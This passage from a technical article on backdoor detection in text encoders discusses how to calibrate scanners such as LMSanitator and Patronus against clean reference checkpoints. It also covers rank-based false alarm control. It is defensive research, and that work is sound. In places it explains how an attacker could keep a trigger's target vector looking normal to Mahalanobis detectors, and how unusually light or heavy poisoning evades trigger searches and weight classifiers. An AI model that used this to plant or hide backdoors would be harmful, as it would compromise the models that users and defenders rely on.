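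Ranks suit typical target vectors badly, however. Suppose half of a target's coordinates are +1 and half are −1, and triggered vectors differ from it only by small independent noise. The target decides which half of the ranking a coordinate falls in, but noise decides its place within that half. Two triggered vectors with a cosine of 0.99 would then have a rank correlation of only 0.75. For a share q of +1s, the figure is

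3q(1 − q)

which is 0 for the POR-1 patterns that consist entirely of +1s or entirely of −1s. Ranking would hide those collapses completely. Real backdoors are probably easier to see than this, because Wei and colleagues found that the trained values differ from the designed ones. If those differences are the same in every triggered text, they also fix the ranks.

### Evidence from detection tasks

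The closest test of these corrections on backdoors uses Mahalanobis distance to catch poisoned inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, introduced DAN, which protects a deployed text classifier:

1. It runs 80% of a clean validation set through the model. For every layer, it computes the mean [CLS] vector of each class and one covariance matrix for all classes.
2. For each new text, it takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in every layer.
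3. It standardizes each layer's distance, using the mean and standard deviation from the other 20% of the validation set.
4. It takes the largest result over all layers and rejects the text if this exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that rejects 5% of clean validation texts.

Across six attacks on BERT, DAN missed on average 0.5% of poisoned texts in one sentiment dataset, 3.1% in another and 9.5% in a dataset of offensive tweets, while it rejected 5% to 6% of clean texts. It also missed under 0.5% of poisoned texts in models that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned from encoders with two task-agnostic backdoors, NeuBA and BadPre. (BadPre ties its trigger to wrong word predictions.)

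The covariance estimate behind the best of these results must have been poor. The first sentiment dataset has only about 1,000 validation texts, which leaves roughly 800 for estimating a covariance matrix over 768 coordinates. DAN worked anyway, presumably because the held-out texts corrected the scale of the distances and most poisoned texts were far away. The same procedure also worked on the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa. It rejected about 4% of clean texts on both, and missed 1% of poisoned texts on RoBERTa and 10% on DeBERTa. This supports scoring each encoder against its own clean texts instead of using one fixed distance for all.

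DAN's results are weaker evidence for whitening itself, because Chen and colleagues varied the layers, the standardization and the way of combining layers, but always used the Mahalanobis distance. The choice of layer had a large effect. On average over four attacks, DAN missed 0.8% of poisoned texts with all layers, 23% with only the sixth layer and 70% with only the last. Those attacks targeted a known task, so the last layer may be more informative for backdoors that fix the output vector.

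DAN also has an easier task than a scanner, because it receives texts that already contain the trigger, which a scanner must first find. Its threshold rejects about 5% of clean texts in any model, so a rejected text does not show that the model has a backdoor.

Reducing anisotropy seems to help detect unusual texts in general. Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026), in *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, turned the classification tasks of MTEB, a collection of tests for text vectors, into anomaly-detection tasks. Standard detectors worked significantly better after a simple correction of the vectors. They also worked better with models trained to judge similarity. But the anomalies in this study are texts from another distribution, in encoders that nobody tampered with. Such texts need not have nearly identical vectors, so the result is more relevant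 to how vectors shift in a collapse than to how they concentrate. The study also gives no error rates for whole models.

### When the suspect model supplies the statistics

All the corrections that need a mean or a covariance take it from the suspect encoder, and an attacker may have influenced both. Suppose the attacker trains the encoder to give a share p of ordinary texts the target vector. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the target from the mean then cannot exceed

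(1 − p) / p

however far the target lies from the other texts. If p is 1%, the limit is 99, whereas an ordinary clean text in 768 dimensions has an average squared distance of 768. Twenty such sentences among 2,000 would make the target look more normal than a normal text, and a detector that rejects only large distances would miss it.

NeuBA may do something like this by accident, as Wei and colleagues suspect. DAN's results suggest the effect was small in the NeuBA models that Chen and colleagues tested, because DAN missed none of the poisoned texts. POR is less likely to distort the statistics, because its training explicitly penalizes changes to clean vectors. Doing it deliberately would also have a drawback for an attacker, because the affected clean texts would all receive the same label.

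A defender can look for this kind of tampering by checking whether any group of unrelated clean sentences has almost identical vectors. The defender can also take the mean and covariance from a trusted checkpoint. This works only if the suspect encoder descends from that checkpoint and has not changed much since, because even training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different outlier dimensions.

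## Which clean checkpoints make a fair comparison

A threshold that suits one group of clean encoders can be wrong for another. A defender sets the threshold using scores from a group called the reference population. The comparison is fair if the suspect encoder, if clean, could be mistaken for another member of that group.

A comparison group of clean checkpoints can be too broad or too narrow. Clean RoBERTa encoders give unrelated texts much more similar vectors than clean BERT encoders do, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging clean RoBERTa encoders could miss a partial collapse in BERT. If the group contains only near-copies of one BERT, an ordinary BERT from another training run may fall outside their narrow range and be wrongly flagged.

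### Different releases of one architecture

Two encoders with the same architecture and size can have different outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions in Google's and Hugging Face's BERT-base checkpoints are in different positions and have opposite signs. A defender who ignored coordinates 308 and 381 because they are outliers in one checkpoint would ignore two ordinary coordinates in the other.

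The numbering of coordinates is arbitrary. If someone reorders the 768 coordinates of an encoder and rearranges all its weights to match, the new encoder does exactly the same job, but its outliers have moved. Random starting weights favour no position either, so separate training runs have no reason to agree. The positions that Kovaleva and colleagues list show no pattern:

| Encoder | Coordinates per vector | Outlier dimensions |
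|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 512 | 276, 444 |
| BERT-medium, as published | 512 | 400, 427 |
| BERT-medium, retrained | 512 | 417 |
| BERT-base, from Hugging Face | 768 | 308, 381 |
| Multilingual BERT | 768 | 159, 327, 757 |
| RoBERTa-base | 768 | 77, 588 |

The BERT-medium that Kovaleva and colleagues retrained has one outlier dimension, in a different position from either of the published model's two. They trained it only on books, so the random seed may not be the only cause of the difference.

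A defender can compare mean cosine, the effective number of dimensions and the largest coordinate's share of the cosine across checkpoints, because none of them depends on the order of the coordinates. Lists of coordinate positions are not comparable in this way because they depend on that order.

The positions still help trace an encoder's ancestry, because outliers from pretraining generally persist through fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues found that even BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, had the same four most common outliers after fine-tuning. A suspect with the same outliers as a known checkpoint is therefore probably related to it. The inference is not certain, because coordinate 588 is an outlier in both RoBERTa and XLM-R, which have different training data. Two unrelated encoders would share their top coordinate by chance only once in 768 cases. Both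 runs may have started from the same default seed, but that is a guess.

### Twenty-five runs of the same recipe

The best available reference population for a BERT-base encoder is the set of 25 checkpoints from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021). The checkpoints differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text, and were meant to help separate the properties of one checkpoint from those of the training procedure.

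Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, measured the geometry of all 25 encoders on short biographies. Average cosine similarity was close to 0.30 throughout, so the seed seems to have little effect on it. But three of the 25 runs were unusual in other ways:

- In run 13, the similarities between texts varied far more than in any other run. The published range is 0.02 to 0.58, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for the others.
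- In runs 10 and 23, the vectors were longer, and the variance of their lengths was five times as large as in other runs.

The published ranges probably show the mean plus or minus the variance, since the cosines of individual pairs would be very unlikely to all fall between 0.28 and 0.32 in 768 dimensions. If so, the standard deviation is about 0.53 in run 13 and 0.14 in the others. A defender would then need about 112 independent pairs of texts to estimate run 13's average similarity with a standard error of 0.05, but only 8 for a typical run.

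Run 13 had a fault that ordinary tests did not expose. Sellam and colleagues had noticed nothing odd about it, and its loss curves looked normal when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained it further for document search. It then failed at search on every dataset. It failed again after they repeated this training with the data in a different order, so the fault came from the original checkpoint.

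Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left run 13 out of their main analysis, which was reasonable for a study of search. But a defender should keep such a run in the reference population because it is clean, and removing unusual clean encoders would make the false alarm rate look lower than it is. Runs 10 and 23 matter too, especially for LMSanitator, whose filter measures spread in absolute units and so depends on vector length.

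Even these 25 runs may not represent the original BERT-base. Sellam and colleagues trained them for two million steps and used long sequences throughout, whereas the original used short ones for 90% of its training. The original scored higher than all 25 on one standard test and lower than all 25 on another. The MultiBERTs are also uncased (they ignore capital letters), while Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on cased versions of BERT.

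### Size, tokenizer, data and training length

The effect of size is hard to predict. Rudman and colleagues counted outliers in the Pythia text generators, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, and found 2 in the model with 70 million parameters, 35 at 160 million and 11 at 410 million. Among encoders, Kovaleva and colleagues found two outliers each in the weights of BERT-small, BERT-medium and BERT-base, and three in BERT-large, for which they had relaxed the test. A defender can't get a rule for adjusting a threshold from one size to another from either set of counts, so the size should match exactly.

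No study appears to have changed only the tokenizer and measured the effect on geometry. The tokenizer is still worth matching because it determines how often each token occurs, and token frequency is one suspected cause of outlier dimensions. It also affects the search for triggers. Wei and colleagues note that BERT's tokenizer splits the trigger "cf" into two pieces, and Patronus can miss a backdoor if it searches for single tokens when the trigger has several.

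The evidence on pretraining data comes mostly from multilingual BERT. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) averaged 10,000 vectors and looked for coordinates more than three standard deviations from the mean. It found one major outlier in English BERT and none in multilingual BERT, although multilingual BERT's vectors were still highly anisotropic. Kovaleva and colleagues found three outlier dimensions in multilingual BERT by inspecting its weights, so the number of outliers depends on the test. The two models also have different tokenizers, so differences between them can't be attributed to pretraining data alone.

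Training length matters because outliers emerge gradually, starting at about 50,000 steps in one BERT-medium model. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that outlier size could be used to test whether pretraining is complete. A lightly trained suspect model therefore needs reference checkpoints trained for a similar number of steps. Sellam and colleagues released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, initially one every 20,000 steps, and these could serve as references.

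### Drift during fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues object to LMSanitator because fine-tuning shifts an encoder's output vectors. The same objection applies to a reference population scored before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for prompt-tuning, where the user trains a few added vectors and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so the shift affects it less in that setting.

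Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, measured the shift in BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned both to judge how similar two sentences are, and computed

I = (smallest F(u)) / (largest F(u)), with F(u) = exp(u · w₁) + exp(u · w₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the encoder's vectors and u runs over their principal directions. I is 1 if the vectors favour no direction and close to 0 if they are strongly anisotropic.

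| Correction before measuring I | BERT, pretrained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pretrained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| Mean subtracted | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Mean and top 12 directions removed | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning made the raw vectors more isotropic, though their isotropy scores remained far from 1. After the top directions were removed, however, the fine-tuned encoders were less isotropic than the pretrained ones, because fine-tuning had stretched the vectors along additional directions. Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers measured isotropy therefore depends on how the scanner corrects its vectors, so a defender has to apply the same correction to the suspect and the reference population. In most layers of the fine-tuned models, the [CLS] vectors were more anisotropic than those of other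 tokens. This pattern held across random seeds, although the numbers changed.

*Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) found the opposite for raw vectors on another task. By the same measure, fine-tuning BERT to recognize users' requests made its vectors less isotropic on every dataset. The difference may be due to the task or to the length of the vectors. Where a shared mean dominates, doubling every vector's length roughly squares I, so 0.1 would become 0.01 even though the vectors' directions stayed the same.

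Fine-tuning can greatly change the variance of a single coordinate. Rudman and colleagues found that it raised the variance of RoBERTa's most variable coordinate from 0.02 to 13.45 on average. A fine-tuned suspect should therefore be compared with clean models that were also fine-tuned, preferably on a similar task, and an encoder that has only been pretrained should be compared with clean encoders at the same stage.

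### The clean models in the scanner studies

Wei and colleagues made 120 clean models for each architecture by fine-tuning one checkpoint from Hugging Face on six datasets with 20 random seeds each. For each of four attacks, they drew 30 of these models at random and counted false alarms. If the draws were independent, the resulting 120 tests covered only about 82 different models.

The 20 fine-tuning seeds add some variety. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a finding that models with different fine-tuning seeds disagree on about 8% of the examples in a standard inference test. But all 120 models inherited the same tokenizer, pretraining data and outlier dimensions from one checkpoint. If that checkpoint had been as unusual as run 13 of the MultiBERTs, all the fine-tuned models could have been unusual in the same way. The largest of the six datasets has only 9,427 training examples,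 so most of the models probably stayed close to the original checkpoint.

A threshold set using copies of one checkpoint could flag many clean models from other pretraining runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of a scanner's score among fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint, and τ the standard deviation between pretraining runs. We can estimate σ from the 120 copies, but not τ. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold three σ above the copies' average would flag 0.13% of further copies. For a clean model from another run, the difference from that average has a variance of about 2τ² + σ², because both parent checkpoints deviate from the typical run. The same threshold would flag about 4% of such models if τ equals σ, and 16% if τ is twice σ. Nobody appears to have measured τ for either scanner.

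Another mismatch in LMSanitator's test is that its clean models had been fine-tuned on classification tasks, while the paper describes no such fine-tuning for the backdoored ones. The two groups may therefore differ in ways unrelated to a backdoor. A better control would repeat the attacker's training without the trigger. For NeuBA and BToP, this means continuing ordinary pretraining on the same text for the same number of steps. For POR, this training would leave the model almost unchanged, because the trained copy starts out identical to its frozen reference.

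Zhao and colleagues instead tested Patronus on one clean checkpoint for each of 15 pretrained models. The two clean sets vary in different respects:

| Source of variation | LMSanitator | Patronus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 4 | 15 |
| Pretraining runs of each model | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning tasks for each run | 6 | no variation |
| Fine-tuning seeds for each task | 20 | no variation |

Patronus's clean checkpoints are better evidence that one pair of thresholds can work across architectures, while LMSanitator's are better evidence that a scanner tolerates ordinary fine-tuning. Neither set shows how often a scanner would flag a second, independently trained BERT.

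The MultiBERTs could fill that gap for BERT-base. Sellam and colleagues also provide a statistical method for such data, the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples pretraining runs and test examples separately. When applied to a scanner, the method would treat each pretraining run as one unit, however many fine-tuned copies that run has.

### When no trusted relative exists

A checkpoint from a well-known repository is not necessarily clean. The two public NeuBA encoders on Hugging Face have names that reveal the attack, but a real attacker would not choose such names.

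A poisoned parent would be especially harmful in a design like LMSanitator's, because all 120 "clean" models could inherit the backdoor, and a suspect from the same parent would then look typical. Kovaleva and colleagues recommend storing checksums, short codes that change if a file changes, to detect tampering with a trained model. But a matching checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the checksum was stored, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

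A clean parent model can also look backdoored. For example, models fine-tuned from OpenAI's original CLIP text encoder may inherit the natural backdoor feature that Wang and colleagues found in that encoder. Comparing a suspect model with its parent helps here, because any feature they share was already present when the parent was released. But the same comparison would miss a real backdoor inherited from the parent.

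Some suspects have no known parent. Training clean encoders to compare them with takes a lot of compute, as each MultiBERTs run took about 4.5 days on 16 specialized chips. The defender could instead compare the suspect with clean encoders of other architectures, after correcting the vectors for outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the five coordinates that contributed most to anisotropy in each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The average cosine between random tokens then never exceeded 0.25, so a few coordinates accounted for much of the difference between these models. Deleting a few coordinates may not work as well for whole-text vectors, since the average cosine between XLM-R sentences was still 0.47 after 18 coordinates were deleted.

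### Clean inputs or clean models

A defender without clean models can still run clean texts through the suspect model and set a threshold from their scores. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for text generators that fill in many masked words at once. Its method, UNMASK, scores each word of a prompt by how strongly it affects the output and how poorly the surrounding words predict it. UNMASK uses one threshold for each model, set using only clean prompts. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger, compared with 54.8% for the best of the methods adapted from other models.

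As with DAN, however, the 5% applies to each input, not to each model. If a defender rejected a model after a single flagged prompt, a clean model tested on 100 independent clean prompts would have a 99.4% chance of being rejected.

Clean texts also cannot show how extreme a case LMSanitator's search can find in a clean encoder, because the search is designed to find extreme cases. The only way to find out is to run the same search on clean encoders.

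Clean models give no information about the suspect's own baseline. Suppose a scanner finds an input that raises the average similarity between texts to 0.96. In an encoder where clean texts already average 0.954, about 87% of the variation between texts remains (0.04 / 0.046). In one where they average 0.64, only 11% remains (0.04 / 0.36), so the same raw score means that only the second encoder has come close to collapse.

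The two kinds of calibration can be combined. The defender first divides the variation that remains after the search by the variation among the suspect model's outputs on clean texts. Running the same search on each clean checkpoint then shows how small this ratio can become without a backdoor. Dividing by the clean-text variation corrects for baseline differences, such as those between BERT and RoBERTa, so the clean checkpoints are needed only to measure how much the corrected score varies.

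## Setting a detection threshold from a few clean models

A defender who has scored some clean checkpoints needs a rule for when a suspect's score is too extreme. Patronus applies the same fixed thresholds to every encoder, while LMSanitator has separate settings for each architecture. The defender could also rank the suspect among clean models and flag it only if almost none of them have scores as extreme. Only ranking controls the false alarm rate directly, but it needs more clean models than many studies have used.

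### Thresholds tuned on backdoored models

Wei and colleagues tuned LMSanitator on five backdoored models of each architecture. This gave distance-loss thresholds of −0.1 for RoBERTa-large, −0.5 for RoBERTa-base and −0.2 for both sizes of BERT, where a lower threshold is stricter. The search's initial learning rate is also ten times higher for RoBERTa than for BERT.

Testing a scanner on five backdoored models reveals the strictest threshold that still detects all five, but not how many clean models would also cross it. The false alarm rate could therefore be high or differ between architectures.

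This kind of tuning does not control the detection rate well either. A scanner that catches only 55% of backdoored models would still catch five out of five about 5% of the time. All five backdoored models were also made with the same attack, BToP, so they are weak evidence about attacks that shift the vectors less.

Clean models may have influenced one of the thresholds. When Wei and colleagues searched for all the target vectors in models they already knew were backdoored, they relaxed RoBERTa-base's threshold from −0.5 to −0.1 and left the other three unchanged. False candidates matter less in that search, so Wei and colleagues may have used the stricter value in the detection test to exclude such candidates. But they did not aim for a particular false alarm rate. Weighting the distance and diversity losses equally kept misses low, but other weights gave fewer false alarms in some architectures.

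### Ranking a suspect among clean models

Suppose a defender has scores from n clean models, and higher scores are more suspicious. The rank rule computes

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

and flags the suspect if p is no larger than the false alarm rate the defender will accept. If 2 of 19 clean models score at least as high as the suspect, p is 3/20, or 15%.

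The rule assumes exchangeability, meaning that a clean suspect is equally likely to take any rank. A clean suspect then has a 1 in n + 1 chance of ranking first and a 2 in n + 1 chance of ranking first or second. A defender who flags only suspects with a p of 5% or less will therefore flag at most 5% of clean ones, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties count in the suspect's favour, so they can only lower this rate.

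With n clean models, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so the defender needs at least 19 clean models to reach 5% and 99 to reach 1%. With the 15 clean models in the Patronus study, the smallest possible p would be 6.3%, even if they all had the same architecture. With the 25 MultiBERTs, it would be 3.8%.

Exchangeability fails if the suspect differs from the clean models in some harmless way that affects the score, such as its training recipe. *TokenScanner* guarded against this by training 120 clean add-ons for each attack it could match, using the same configurations as the backdoored add-ons but no backdoor objective. Exchangeability also fails if the defender tunes the scanner on the clean models and then ranks a new suspect against them, since the settings will suit the models used for tuning. It can't be assumed either if the defender scans a model only because its vectors already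 looked odd.

An attacker cannot raise the false alarm rate by designing a backdoor, because the guarantee concerns only clean suspects. But the rule does not guarantee detection, and it will miss a backdoor that keeps the score within the clean range.

A defender with few clean models might prefer to count standard deviations from their average, which can give a much smaller p. But this assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution, which a few models cannot test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of such a score misleading. Among 512 texts from a backdoored text generator, the only one related to the backdoor had a standardized score of 7.4, but a meaningless string of digits scored even higher. If the scores were normally distributed, chance would produce a score of 7.4 or higher less than once in a trillion texts.

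The rank rule also works with scanners that only answer yes or no. If LMSanitator flags a suspect, p is one plus the number of clean models it flagged, divided by 61 for the tests at [CLS]:

| Architecture | Clean models flagged | p for a flagged suspect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 of 60 | 1.6% |
| BERT-large | 8 of 60 | 15% |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 of 60 | 16% |
| RoBERTa-large | 7 of 60 | 13% |

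A flag would be significant at the 5% level only for a BERT-base model, and only if the suspect is exchangeable with the clean BERT-base models, which are all fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint. For the other three architectures, a numerical score would be more useful than a flag, because it could distinguish a suspect that barely crosses the threshold from one far beyond it. The score could be the largest shift among the candidates that pass the scanner's filters.

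### An example with invented scores

The scores in this example are invented, and chosen so that the rules disagree. Each one is the highest average cosine similarity between different texts that a search can produce in a model. Nineteen clean RoBERTa-base models have these scores:

0.921, 0.926, 0.930, 0.933, 0.935, 0.938, 0.940, 0.942, 0.944, 0.946, 0.948, 0.950, 0.952, 0.954, 0.957, 0.960, 0.963, 0.968, 0.974

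The suspect is another clean RoBERTa-base, with a score of 0.955. A fixed threshold of 0.90 flags it and all 19 other clean models. Suppose the defender instead tunes the threshold for RoBERTa to 0.951, the lowest score among five backdoored models. This threshold catches all five backdoors, but it also flags the suspect and 7 of the 19 clean models. Five of the 19 score at least as high as the suspect, so the rank rule gives p = 6/20, or 30%, and the defender does not flag it.

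Suppose a backdoored BERT-base scores 0.88, while 19 clean BERT-base models score between 0.58 and 0.76. Five other BERT models, backdoored with a stronger attack, all score at least 0.93.

| Rule | Clean RoBERTa (0.955) | Backdoored BERT (0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.90 | flagged | missed |
| Threshold per architecture, from backdoored models (0.951 and 0.93) | flagged | missed |
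| Rank among 19 clean models, flagged if p ≤ 5% | not flagged (p = 30%) | flagged (p = 5%) |

The rank rule can also miss a backdoor. A backdoored RoBERTa with a score of 0.970 would have a p of 10%, because one clean model scores 0.974. With only 19 clean models, one unusually high clean score can cause the rule to miss every backdoored model that scores below it. Correcting each score for the model's own clean baseline before ranking may help.

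### How much a clean record proves

If a scanner flags none of n independent clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. A scanner with a higher false alarm rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. For Patronus, which flagged none of 15 clean models, the limit is 18%. For LMSanitator on BERT-base, with none of 60 flagged at [CLS], it is 5%.

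The same formula shows how far the rank rule's false alarm rate can stray from its nominal value. With 19 clean models and a 5% limit, the threshold is in effect the highest clean score. The rate averages 5% over the sets of 19 the defender might have drawn, but the defender has only one set. If its highest score happens to be low, the threshold will flag more than 5% of later clean models.

| Clean models | Average false alarm rate with the highest clean score as threshold | 95% upper limit on the rate for one set |
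|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 31% |
| 15 | 6.3% | 18% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 11% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

A defender who wants to be 95% confident of a rate below 5% therefore needs 59 clean models instead of 19. For a rate below 1%, the number rises from 99 to 299.

All these limits assume that the models are independent, but fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint are not. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, 60 copies provide about as much information as 9 independent models (60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 8.7). The upper limit for BERT-base would then be about 29% instead of 5%. If the copies always gave the same result, they would count as one model and the limit would be 95%. Nobody has measured this correlation for LMSanitator.

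### Evidence from tests of detectors

TrojAI, a US government research programme, ran contests in which the organizers tested teams' detectors on hidden models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms as a persistent problem. Some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data that acted like triggers, and detectors often flagged these models.

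The organizers originally asked for probabilities and scored them by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, a detector that gives it a 90% chance of being backdoored receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance receives 6.9. The early detectors often classified models correctly at a 50% threshold, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting them and learned to avoid extreme values.

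The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. ROC-AUC is computed without choosing a threshold, so a defender whose detector has a good ROC-AUC still has to find one. Suppose clean and backdoored BERTs score 0.1 and 0.3, while clean and backdoored RoBERTas score 0.6 and 0.8. The ROC-AUC is 1 within each architecture, but no single threshold separates clean from backdoored models across both. Pooling the two architectures in equal numbers lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.75.

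Architecture had little effect on the best detectors in several text rounds of the contests, but in an August 2023 round on question answering, they classified 94% of MobileBERT models correctly and only 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. In a 2021 round on named entity recognition, accuracy was 78% for models that used BERT's vectors and 87% for the others. These figures combine false alarms and misses, so they do not show which kind of error caused the differences. In an April 2021 sentiment round, the selected detectors classified 92% of models without a trigger correctly, which implies a false alarm rate of about 8%.

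Reese and colleagues also show why a defender should not tune and test on the same models. One team's early detectors did very well on the training models but poorly on two hidden sets. In some later rounds, the organizers released only one clean and one backdoored model for calibration. With one clean model, the rank rule cannot give a p below 50%, so detectors in those rounds had to rely on other assumptions.

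In a March 2021 round, some of the supposedly clean models were poisoned. Such mislabeling weakens the rank rule. If one of 19 reference models has a strong backdoor, the p-value for a suspect with a weaker one cannot fall below 2/20, or 10%. With 39 reference models, it could fall to 2/40, or 5%.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether detectors that do well on a standard benchmark also catch backdoors trained in unusual ways. They compared two methods that search for triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, with a classifier trained on statistics of model weights. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, the results were:

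| Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4% | 81% |
| DBS | 17% | 69% |
| Weight classifier | 0% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base at three training intensities. Moderate training used ordinary settings and stopped once the attack worked on 70% of texts. Conservative training used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, while aggressive training used a higher learning rate and ran for 200 epochs. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

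Conservative and aggressive training hinder detection for different reasons. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss that a trigger search tries to minimize was about 5.0 at the true trigger after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could find the right words and still reject them. After aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat around the trigger, which gave the search little guidance. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled the examples the weight classifier had learned from.

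These attacks target a known task. Yan and colleagues' experiment shows that a threshold tuned on typical attacks can miss unusual ones. Because they varied only the backdoored models, it does not show whether unusual training also causes more false alarms on clean models.

The strength of the backdoor also matters for some detectors. Reese and colleagues ran question-answering detectors on models whose backdoors worked much less reliably than those in the original test, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. But in a round on larger language models, the results of four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors varied widely on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst detector did little better than chance.

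A scanner can also fail completely on a kind of poisoning it was not designed for. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a text generator repeat poisoned training examples it has memorized, and then looks for triggers in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. (With 13 independent models, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 21%.)

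Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released version on 18 models with poisoning tied to a task, such as writing verse, instead of a trigger word. The median score was 0.143 for these 18 and 0.169 for 8 clean models. The highest poisoned score was 0.241 and the highest clean score was 0.382, so any threshold low enough to catch a poisoned model would also have flagged a clean one. The scanner detected two of four models that had a trigger word, with scores of 0.863 and 1.000.

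One weakness of the rank rule is that it ignores how far a model scores above the clean models. In this test, both detected models scored more than twice as high as any clean model, but with 8 clean models their p-value is still 1/9, or 11%. A defender could reasonably investigate such a model further, but could not claim a 5% false alarm rate.

Sun and colleagues developed their own method for this kind of poisoning. It selects the three tasks on which fine-tuning changed a model's predictions most, and scores each by the largest share of responses that contain the same new phrase. It flags the model if any score reaches 0.60. This threshold matches their definition of a successful attack and does not depend on clean models. When they gave the method the right task, it caught 64 of 108 poisoned models. The highest of 430 scores from clean models was 0.489, and a threshold just above that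 would have caught 77 poisoned models with no false alarms in this sample.

That lower threshold would be unsafe for the complete method, because the 430 clean scores did not come from the tasks the method selects. One clean model scored 0.74 on a selected task because fine-tuning had taught it to use the phrase "make sure" often. The clean models used to set the threshold therefore have to go through the selection step too.

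The number of tests per model matters for the same reason. The method flagged none of 8 clean models with three selected tasks, 2 with five, and 3 with ten. When Sun and colleagues tested all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of 30 clean models. The number of restarts in LMSanitator matters in the same way, so each clean model needs exactly as many restarts as the suspect model.

### Why most flags would be false

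How far the rarity of backdoors undermines a flag is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

LMSanitator's overall detection rate was 91.7% and its false alarm rate was 6.0%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by about 15. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, only about 1.5% of flagged models are poisoned.

The next table keeps the same detection rate and varies the other two numbers. Each cell gives the share of flagged models that are poisoned.

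| False alarm rate | 1 in 10 models poisoned | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 63% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 48% |

If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the false alarm rate must be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. The rank rule needs about 1,090 clean models to reach that rate.

The overall figure of 1.5% also combines architectures with different results. At [CLS], a flag multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by only about 7 for BERT-large and both sizes of RoBERTa, so about 0.7% of flagged models would be poisoned. The factor for BERT-base is unknown because LMSanitator raised no false alarms there. If the true false-alarm rate is at the 5% upper limit, the factor is about 20.

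A second scanner would help if the two scanners' errors were independent. Two flags from scanners as accurate as LMSanitator would then raise the share of poisoned models from 1.5% to about 19%. But if both compare output vectors, the same anisotropy or outlier dimension could cause errors in both, and the second flag would add little information. Repeating the same scan may not help either. The complete method in *Localize-and-Detect* flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in all three runs with different random seeds.

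### A calibration procedure

This procedure is a synthesis of the findings and calculations above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Decide what a flag will lead to and how many false alarms are acceptable. A 5% rate may be fine if a flag only leads to a closer look, but not if it means rejecting the model.
2. Collect clean checkpoints that match the suspect's architecture, size and stage of training, and count independent pretraining runs instead of fine-tuned copies. The minimum is 19 for a 5% rate and 99 for 1%. If a few of them might be poisoned, collect more.
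3. Choose the scanner's settings on other models. Then fix everything that could affect the score, including the sentences, the search modes, the number of restarts and any correction of the vectors.
4. Run the complete scan on every clean checkpoint and on the suspect, and record one number for each. If the scan has several modes or reads several kinds of token, combine their results into that number in the same way for every model. The scans themselves are cheap. LMSanitator takes about six minutes for a RoBERTa-base on one consumer graphics card, so 99 of them would take about ten hours.
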